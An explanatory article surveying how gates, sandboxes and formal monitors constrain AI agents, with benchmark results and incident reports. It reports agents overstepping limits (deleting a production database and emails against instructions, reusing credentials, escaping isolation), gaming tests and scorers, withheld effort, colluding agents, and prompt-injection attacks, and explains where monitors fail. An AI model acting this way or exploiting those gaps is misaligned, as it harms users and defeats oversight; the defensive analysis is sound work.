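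The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine of the 4,745 runs, and in each, untrusted data had entered another agent's instruction. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, so this test provides no evidence of how much the method would help it against stronger attacks.

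Multi-CaMeL prevented planted text from adding new calls. But because these experiments used no policies on data, the tested system would not have stopped that text from supplying a wrong address to a call already in the program. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Multi-CaMeL has CaMeL's first tracking gap but avoids the second by not rerunning failed programs.

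On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the model had written its program before seeing any data. In some runs, an agent had no records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby ones. The coordinator's program then used those records as if they were correct.

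### Trial runs of shell commands

All these systems assume that software can determine what each tool does. This assumption fails for a shell, because one command can start a script that reads files, changes them and contacts other machines. Sistla and colleagues built Tether for agents that use a shell, and unlike CaMeL, it does not rely on an honest model.

Tether handles each command in these steps:

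1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls and holds each outgoing network request at a proxy, a program through which all the traffic passes.
3. It translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 types, including read, write, copy and upload.
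4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels of the files involved.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The proxy forwards or drops each request during the trial run. Discarding the layer undoes changes to files, but it cannot recall a request that Tether has already forwarded.

In Sistla and colleagues' main example, a file holds a company's inventory and has the label "sensitive". The agent may read the inventory for local checks and upload a public status report to GitHub, but it must not upload the inventory. It proposes three commands:

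| Command | Abstract action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Upload | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that checks each request separately, as Cedar and OpenShell do, must allow both or block both. Tether blocks the third because the copy has changed the report's label. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the inventory's label passes to the temporary file and then to the report.

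A log of past events is a poor substitute for labels. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar from Amazon Web Services, can apply rules to earlier events, but it needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With three kinds of action that copy data, covering chains of up to four copies takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five is still missed. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block reports that contain nothing from the inventory.

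Tether also has to over-approximate data flow. System calls show which files a program read and wrote, but not what it did with their contents. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second inherits the first one's label even if the contents are unrelated. If a command prints a file's contents, they enter the agent's context, and files the agent later writes from its context also inherit the printed file's label.

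### What Tether's proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules for their experiments and proved in Lean that it has seven properties:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided that the context contains none at the start.
- Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot gain administrator privileges.
- The agent cannot create, change or delete a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions.
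- Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, even those exceptions no longer apply, except for cache files.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services.
- No data reaches a machine on the blocklist.
- If a task has a list of permitted machines, the agent can contact only those, local machines and the application's services.

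The proofs cover sequences of allowed actions of any length. The proof of the first property is by induction. Data enters the agent's context only when the agent reads a file or its details, or receives a network response, and the rules forbid both kinds of action if the data is secret. Copying a secret file also copies its label, so the agent cannot get around the rules by reading the copy. Therefore, if the context contains no secret data before an action, it contains none afterwards. A language model helped write the proofs, but this does not weaken them, because Lean checks every step.

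The theorems apply to abstract actions, and no proof shows that Tether derives the right actions from a command's system calls. Linux has many ways to copy a file. If Tether failed to recognise one, the copy would keep its public label and the agent could upload it, even though the theorems remained true.

Sistla and colleagues tested this step by generating chains of file operations with known correct labels. They carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also ran Tether against an agent trying to get around it. Both kinds of test exposed faults, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. The final 0% is only weak evidence that no faults remain, because the agent attempted just ten tasks and the developers had fixed the faults it exposed.

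Tether's trusted computing base includes Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system, the tracing software, the file layer and the proxy. Tether blocks some ways of moving data that its tracing cannot follow, such as shared memory. It can inspect encrypted web traffic only when the traffic goes to the simulated services in the experiments.

### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, which cover system administration and software engineering. Each benchmark includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent also pursues a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor from the coding agent Claude Code, which they ran with Claude Sonnet 5. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

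| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it checked the command without observing what the script did. Giving it the policy reduced false alarms but made it miss more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted machines inconsistently. On LinuxArena alone, the gap between Auto Mode and Tether was small. Auto Mode with the policy blocked 143 of 145 harmful runs there. It also blocked 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether blocked 5.0% of them.

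Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 came from contact with machines not listed in the task. An operator might want to review many of these actions anyway. The other 17 false alarms came from over-approximation. For example, a search through every folder opens secret files, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model and because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. Both rates could be worse on unfamiliar tasks. The recorded agents could not react to being blocked, so the test does not measure how many tasks an agent would complete under Tether.

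Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would be a burden in ordinary use, because harmful runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one.

The perfect score also doesn't cover runs outside Tether's scope. Among the remaining runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required a judgement about content. For instance, an agent might make a harmful change to code in a file it is allowed to edit. A useful change to the same file can produce the same abstract actions and labels, so no formal monitor of this kind can block one and allow the other.

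A further 36.3% and 71.5% of those remaining runs used background processes or databases, whose effects Tether does not model. A stricter policy can detect these and either block them or ask the user, whether or not they are harmful. Sistla and colleagues do not report how many harmless runs this policy would interrupt. They suggest adding a trusted language model as a classifier to judge content, but the guarantee would then hold only when the classifier is right.

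## Reports from deployed agents

Benchmarks contain only the failures that researchers thought to include. Companies and users have also published accounts of agents that failed in real work, and of the rules they added afterwards. These accounts can show that a failure or a repair happened, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, and the companies that operate agents choose which failures to publish. Harmful actions that a gate blocked are rarely reported either. Rates have to come from controlled tests, such as those that measure how often current models cheat on tasks.

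### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering) investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), written by two of its engineers, describes what Microsoft changed after a year in production. In the first design, the code that the model wrote ran on the same machine as the harness and the credentials. This led to four failures, none of which involved an attacker.

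| What the agent did | Control that Microsoft describes | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its access to GitHub expired, so it rebuilt the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials | The agent's code runs in a small virtual machine that contains neither the harness nor any real credentials | Harmful use of access the agent is supposed to have |
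| It had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded a test screenshot to a free public website | A boundary outside the virtual machine refuses connections to unapproved destinations | Private data sent to an approved destination |
| It came across a customer's password or key in some code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder to leave it alone | A filter, still in an internal trial, removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them | Secrets that the filter doesn't recognise |
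| It shut down a virtual machine after completing three of five required safety checks | A person must approve every change | Mistakes by the person |

The first control requires a proxy on the boundary, because programs such as git still have to log in. These programs now receive a handle, a placeholder that works only at the proxy. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, the approved destination and the approved operation. It then puts a short-lived real credential into the request and cancels the handle. A handle for one repository therefore can't open another, and the agent has no real credential to steal. These checks are exact, whereas the filter in the third row has to classify text as secret or not.

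An exact rule could also have prevented the fourth failure by forbidding the agent to shut down a machine unless the trace contained all five successful checks of that machine. Soteria's rule about flown flights has the same form. In the incident, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead with the shutdown because the situation resembled one in which a shutdown had been safe. Under the rule, the machine would have kept running, at some expense, until the service recovered or a person intervened. Mehta and Agarwal add that the agent's command took a path that the approval policy never intercepted, so the gate would have had to cover that path too.

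The agent can currently read without approval but needs a person's approval to make changes, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, because restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. It is therefore building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would then go ahead without a person's approval. The guard can misjudge actions, so giving the agent this extra freedom would also allow the errors that Ray's theorems describe.

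A further layer limits the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is using it. Otherwise, a user with few permissions could use the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do directly, or plant a false memory that affects an administrator's later session.

Mehta and Agarwal give no figures for incidents before and after these changes, or for how much work the agent completes. Their account is good evidence that the failures happened, but it doesn't measure how well the new design works. They also report two gaps they have since closed. An action blocked through one tool was still possible through another channel, and an external tool server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server.

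### Amazon's gateway

*Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), by Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker, describes a simpler arrangement for agents in the cloud. Each session runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway. The gateway decides which tools the agent has and checks every call against rules in Cedar, the language whose formal model has machine-checked proofs. The network restriction is meant to ensure that every outside effect passes through the interface, as Moon and Varshney's theorem requires. The Cedar proofs don't cover this restriction, so an operator has to trust it separately.

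Brooker's example is a customer-service agent that issues refunds. The policy he states in words is that no refund may exceed the original price and each order may receive only one refund. His Cedar rule, however, lets a user called "refund-agent" call the refund tool if the amount is below 500. It would allow a refund of 499 for a 20-dollar order, and even ten such refunds in a row. To enforce the stated policy, the gateway would also need the order's price and a record of past refunds.

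Even under the weaker rule, no planted instruction can make the agent issue a single refund of 5,000 through this tool, but somebody else has to handle every legitimate refund of 500 or more. Brooker notes that the tools must not have unexpected side effects, which the gateway could not prevent. He doesn't report how the gateway has performed in use.

### The deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The same request deleted the backups. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC's *Good Morning America* that the deletion took about nine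 seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described the loss of months of data, but Leib reported that the data had since been restored.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials failed to match. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them. Botcrawl adds that the agent found the Railway access token in files unrelated to its task.

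The ban on destructive commands was therefore only a written instruction to the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's interface required no confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and tokens with broad permissions worked across environments.

Any of three exact rules would have stopped the deletion, at different costs:

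- A token that works only in staging would have cost this task nothing, because the agent had no reason to touch production.
- A ban on contacting Railway would also have stopped the agent from doing legitimate work there, such as deploying a new version.
- If Railway had required a person to confirm each deletion of a volume, developers would have lost a few seconds each time, though scripts that routinely create and delete temporary volumes would have had to wait.

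Railway could also have accepted the request but kept the data for a day before erasing it. Edit automata hold back actions in the same way, and the delay would have required only a day's storage. A gate that checked only the names of Cursor's tools would have been much weaker than any of these, because the same tool can run a command that deletes a volume and one that only lists volumes.

### The deleted email

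In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. She sent commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* confirms the incident and quotes Yue calling it a "rookie mistake". The AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), describes only an attempt to delete emails.

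Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives Yue's explanation. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained far more text, which she believes triggered compaction, a process that shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. The instruction to wait was lost as a result. The earlier testing had given Yue false confidence because the test inbox was too small to reveal this problem.

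A gate would have kept the rule outside the conversation, where compaction could not remove it. The rule could let the agent delete a message only if the user has approved a list containing that message's identifier. A program can check this safety property exactly. Yue had already asked for suggestions first, so the rule would have added only one approval per list. But with thousands of emails, she might have approved a long list without reading it, and the gate would have allowed every mistaken deletion on it.

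Her commands to stop failed for a similar reason. They reached the agent as more text for the model to process. The revocation rule from the earlier example would have sent them to the gate, which would have blocked every later deletion. The rule could not have restored messages already deleted, but the gate could have limited that damage by replacing each deletion with a move to a recoverable folder.

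### OpenAI's pause and its new containment

PocketOS and Yue had relied on instructions where they needed enforcement. OpenAI had isolated its training environment, but one of its research models still gained limited internet access on September 20, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account of the response. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours.

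OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, published by the Associated Press on September 26, linked the pause to a separate disclosure about agents on government websites. He wrote that OpenAI made the decision on September 25, a few hours after that disclosure, but OpenAI later said the pause began on September 20. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

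The rule that nothing in the training environment may connect to the internet was simple and exact, but it failed because its enforcement had a gap. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the wider ban in October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the full arrangement. According to 日本時事新聞, a sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer beneath it, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has groups of its strongest models try to break through these barriers. If they fail, that would be evidence against easy escapes, but not proof.

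If a model reaches the internet, the system now alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If detection again took 15 minutes, an automatic stop would leave the model with access for about 16 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. Even 35 seconds would have been too long for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. A fast stop can limit a series of harmful actions, but preventing the first one requires a gate that blocks the action before it takes effect.

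The immediate effect of the pause was 11 days without training or testing the most capable models. Training without an internet connection also means that tasks that need web pages have to use stored or simulated ones. OpenAI accepts these drawbacks in research because it believes alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm there. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

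The isolation ends when employees start using a model for real work, after a safety review. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring at that stage. An exact ban on all connections suits training because most training tasks don't need them. An employee's assistant would be of little use without connections, and once it is allowed to change source code, a rule about connections doesn't distinguish good changes from harmful ones.

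### Rules that never take effect

Operators usually notice when a gate blocks too much, because people complain. If a gate fails to load its rules, nobody complains, and the gate's log looks the same as a working gate's log as long as the agent behaves well.

In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, a company's rule passes through several steps before it applies. The company writes its rules in a file called managed-settings.json. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that stops developers from turning off permission prompts and letting the agent act without asking. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it every hour. For the settings it supports, the file overrides the developer's own configuration.

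Each of these steps can fail without an obvious sign. Every setting in the file is optional, so a file that omits the ban is still valid. If the software ignores names it doesn't recognise, a misspelled setting has the same effect as a missing one. GitHub's June announcement told administrators to put the ban in settings.json, but the July announcement uses the new name, so a program that looked only for the new file would miss a ban in the old one. A correct change can also take up to an hour to reach someone who is already signed in, which is a long delay for revoking an agent's permissions.

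The ban also at first covered only Copilot's command-line tool and the editor VS Code. GitHub (2026) extended the company-wide file to the Copilot app and cloud agent in late July, and described any program outside the policy as "a gap". A company that added the ban in June could therefore have wrongly believed for several weeks that it covered all of Copilot.

Other operators have had similar trouble with network rules. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a case in which a misconfigured test environment, run by another company, allowed Anthropic's model to reach the internet. The same mistake is possible with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft's *Security overview* describes a proxy that limits the agent's code to known services, but *Network integration* lists "unrestricted" as the default of three network modes. Microsoft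 recommends that mode only for short tests without sensitive data. A customer who never changes the default may lack the control that would have stopped the screenshot upload.

Software that checks a policy file before deployment can catch misspelled names and values of the wrong type. It can't confirm that every running agent has loaded the file, so an operator also needs a test on the live system. For example, the operator can attempt a harmless action that the policy forbids, such as contacting a test server, from each agent's environment and trigger an alarm if it succeeds. This test requires almost no resources. It would also detect a gate that has crashed, or one that a tool bypasses if the test uses that tool.

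Designers can also choose what happens when the rules are missing. Cedar denies by default, so an empty policy stops the agent completely. But if the file containing a ban on skipping permission prompts is missing, the ban disappears and the agent has more freedom. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. A fault in the safety system therefore interrupts everyone's work, and an operator who cannot tolerate such interruptions needs a backup for the safety system as well as for the data.

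## Arguments over harms inside permitted actions

Even when a gate has loaded the right rules and covers every path, an agent can still do harm with actions that the rules permit. How much this matters depends on the harm. It helps to ask whether a rule can express the harm as a condition on actions, whether a gate can check that condition before the action takes effect, and how much useful work an operator would lose by forbidding every action that could cause it.

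| Harm | Can a rule on actions state it? | Can a gate check it in time? | Work lost under a complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access and spending | Yes | Yes, once someone has listed the permissions | Tasks that need a permission nobody has granted |
| Irreversible deletion | Yes | Yes | Little, if storage can keep old versions |
| Subtle flaw in a permitted code change | Only if someone has specified what the code must do | Rarely | All programming |
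| Cheating on a task | In part: tampering and forbidden sources of answers | Those parts only | From almost nothing to the whole task |
| Withheld effort | No | No | No action to ban |
| Misleading advice | No | Only with a fallible judge | All advice in free text |
| Slow accumulation of resources | Yes, for resources that software can count | Yes, with a running total | Services that need to grow |
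| Coordination among agents | In part: which channels they use, but not what they signal | Channels only | Teamwork between agents |

The theorems on safety properties, comparison and semantic predicates largely determine the answers in the first two columns. The last column matters because a crude ban can prevent a harm that no gate can detect, as long as people can do without the banned actions.

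### Access, spending and deletion

In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents that summer. Exact rules work best against harms of this kind. An unauthorised action is one outside a set of permissions, so once an operator has written those permissions down, a gate only has to compare each request with the list. The rules don't cover an agent's misuse of access it needs for its work.

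A rule against deletion has to cover everything that destroys data. An agent that overwrites accounts.csv with an empty file destroys the accounts without calling a delete function. Storage that keeps every old version for a month protects against both deletion and overwriting, and still lets the agent tidy up. Apart from the disk space it uses, its main drawback is that a person would have to approve any immediate erasure, such as removing a password posted by mistake.

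Users often notice these harms. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. The reports are unverified and don't show how often agents misbehave, but they suggest that simple rules would address a good share of the complaints.

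### Flaws in permitted code

The same collection contains only 15 reports of hidden backdoors. This count is weak evidence of how common backdoors are, because a backdoor may go unnoticed for years, while a user who loses a folder finds out quickly.

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software that enforces the assistant's daily cap of 500. The correct test is the first line below, and the agent replaces it with the second:

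```
total + amount <= 500
total <= 500
```

If Ana has already received 450, the new test lets through a transfer of 400. Small payments still go through as before, so a quick trial won't expose the problem. A gate on the agent's tools cannot distinguish this edit from a useful one, as with the code changes outside Tether's scope.

An operator can forbid an agent to edit the few files that enforce the agent's limits without much hindering its work. If the ban covered every file that could hide a flaw, the agent could no longer program. Most operators will therefore rely on tests and human review, which make flaws rarer but can miss a carefully hidden one. The reviewer faces the same problem whether the agent planted the flaw or made a mistake, because the line of code is the same.

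### What Gray Swan's scenarios measure

An agent cheats on a task, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the task's checks but defeats their purpose. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

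In the test, an agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
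|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test cannot rank the best models precisely, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. The rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to offer shortcuts, and they don't measure how many of those shortcuts a gate would have stopped.

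An exact rule could have stopped the deletion in the build cache if the cache recorded which teams were using each file. Tampering with a scorer is even easier to prevent, because honest work never requires write access to it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with other kinds of shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Some agents skipped verification steps, which a gate can prevent by rejecting a result until the trace contains the required check. Others inferred answers from data stored near the task, and the operator can move that data elsewhere.

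Written instructions are a weak substitute for such rules. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned, and cheating shifted from searching the web for published solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. A sandbox could block both methods, but an agent without web access also couldn't read legitimate documentation.

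Other cheats use only permitted actions. For example, an agent can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, using the same kinds of edits as it would for an honest solution. Detecting this normally takes a person or a language model, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni's benchmark plants known shortcuts in the tasks so that ordinary software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes measurement exact for the planted shortcuts, but a deployed agent may find others.

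People sometimes disagree about whether an agent has cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to show its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and did not disclose this. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. A gate could easily block the engine, but someone first has to decide whether the task permits it.

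### Withheld effort and misleading advice

A model withholds effort when it deliberately does worse than it could. Suppose an agent reviews some code, finds ten security flaws and reports three. Its trace breaks no rule, and a less capable agent doing its best might produce the same trace. The harm is the difference between what the agent did and what it could have done, and a record of its actions contains only what it did.

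An operator can require evidence of work, for instance by rejecting any review whose trace doesn't show that the agent opened every file. But the agent can open every file and still not report the flaws it finds. Auditors can do better by planting known flaws and counting how many the agent reports, though this count doesn't guarantee that the agent reports other flaws. A model that recognises the planted flaws can report those and withhold the rest.

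Advice can cause harm through a person whose actions the gate doesn't check. The assistant's daily payment cap of 500 doesn't apply to its user. If the assistant writes that the builder's account number has changed, the user may send 2,400 to a thief from their own banking app. The gate would have allowed one short message and recorded no payment.

Templates can protect particular facts. If ordinary software inserts the account number from a saved record, the model cannot misstate it, and the user loses nothing. No template covers a question such as whether to accept the builder's quote, where the assistant could mislead the user by mentioning only the good reviews. Banning free text would prevent this, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing most of what people want from it.

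### Resources that add up and agents that cooperate

An agent can also gather power through steps that each look reasonable. If a rule lets it rent two new servers a day and it never returns any, it can have 730 after a year. A limit of 20 servers at any one time prevents this and needs only a single counter, which goes up when the agent rents a server and down when it returns one. The drawback is that if a website needs 30 servers during a sale, somebody has to approve the extra ten.

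Such a counter covers only the resources its designers listed. It can track servers, money, credentials and copies of a model, but not the goodwill of employees who rely on the agent or knowledge of how the company's approvals work. As with the daily cap, all copies of the agent must share one total.

Coordination among agents became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) asked the British government what the incident meant for its safety framework.

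A rule that lets agents write only to approved channels would cover that bulletin board exactly, provided that no other path exists. As with the scheduling assistant's choice of slots, the rule cannot stop agents from hiding signals in approved messages. Agents can also collude without communicating. A company might require one agent to write a code change and a second to approve it, and a gate can check that the two agents are different. If both run the same model and share a hidden aim, the second can approve a flawed change from the first without any message between them.

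Bad behaviour can also spread without a plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after reading a cheat that had been accepted, and 34% cheated after reading one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

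If a gate blocks a cheat but leaves it in the shared record, the other agents on the team may therefore learn it. Software could enforce an exact rule that keeps rejected submissions out of the record. The rule would be easy to enforce, but teammates would also learn less from honest failures. It also wouldn't stop agents from learning cheats that the reviewer accepted by mistake, and Vaid's agents copied accepted cheats almost every time.

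### Guarantees that include a model of the world

Some researchers want guarantees about consequences, which would cover harmful uses of permitted actions. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control very powerful AI only if the software and hardware around it carry proofs that they meet human requirements. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software extracts the algorithm a neural network learned, rewrites it in Python, and proves in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. He also suggests that the law should prohibit artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds, much as it prohibits selling drugs without them.

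Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In a probabilistic version, the statement to prove is

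*P*_W(the specification fails) ≤ δ,

where *W* is the world model, *P*_W is the probability that it assigns, and δ is the largest risk that people will accept.

An example from a chemical plant shows why ruling out harm in the world needs the extra part. Suppose an agent can issue the command open(valve), which adds five litres of a reactive liquid to a tank that must stay at or below 90°C.

| Plant state | Temperature before | Heating per litre | Temperature after open(valve) |
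|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump running | 75°C | 1°C | 80°C |
| Cooling pump stopped | 75°C | 4°C | 95°C |

A rule on the command alone has to allow both cases or forbid both. The agent's trace isn't enough to tell the cases apart, because the pump may have failed without any action by the agent. A gate needs information about the state of the plant and how the command will change it. It can then apply an exact rule that allows the command only if the present temperature plus five times the heating per litre is at most 90.

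Uncertainty makes the rule stricter. When the pump has stopped, opening the valve is safe up to 70°C if each litre adds exactly 4°C. If the thermometer can read up to 3°C too low, and engineers know only that each litre adds between 3°C and 5°C, the gate must allow for the worst case of 3°C of error plus 25°C of heating. It can then permit the command only at readings up to 62°C. This blocks some harmless operations, but the guarantee covers all the cases in the model.

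But if residue in the tank raises the heating to 8°C per litre, a tank at 62°C reaches 102°C. The tank overheats even though the proof contains no error, because the engineers left the residue out of the world model. Chemists can at least run experiments to look for such omissions. To cover the misleading email about a builder's account, the world model would have to predict what a particular person will believe and do.

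### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, supports work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme's Technical Area 2 was originally meant to support building a general-purpose system of this kind, but ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that area as cancelled. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for Technical Area 2 and had widened Technical Area 1 from the control of physical systems to a toolkit for mathematical assurance in general, including software and hardware verification.

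ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes tools that let "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified artifacts. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will apply them to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor. ARIA gives the rapid progress of AI as its reason. As an example, the thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

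The cancellation is therefore not evidence that world models have failed, but the programme now focuses on code and hardware designs, which people can describe exactly, and less on physical systems, which are hard to describe exactly.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the wider proposals will not overcome the hard part for the foreseeable future. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not show that the landing would succeed, or rule out failure from a faulty transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software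 would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

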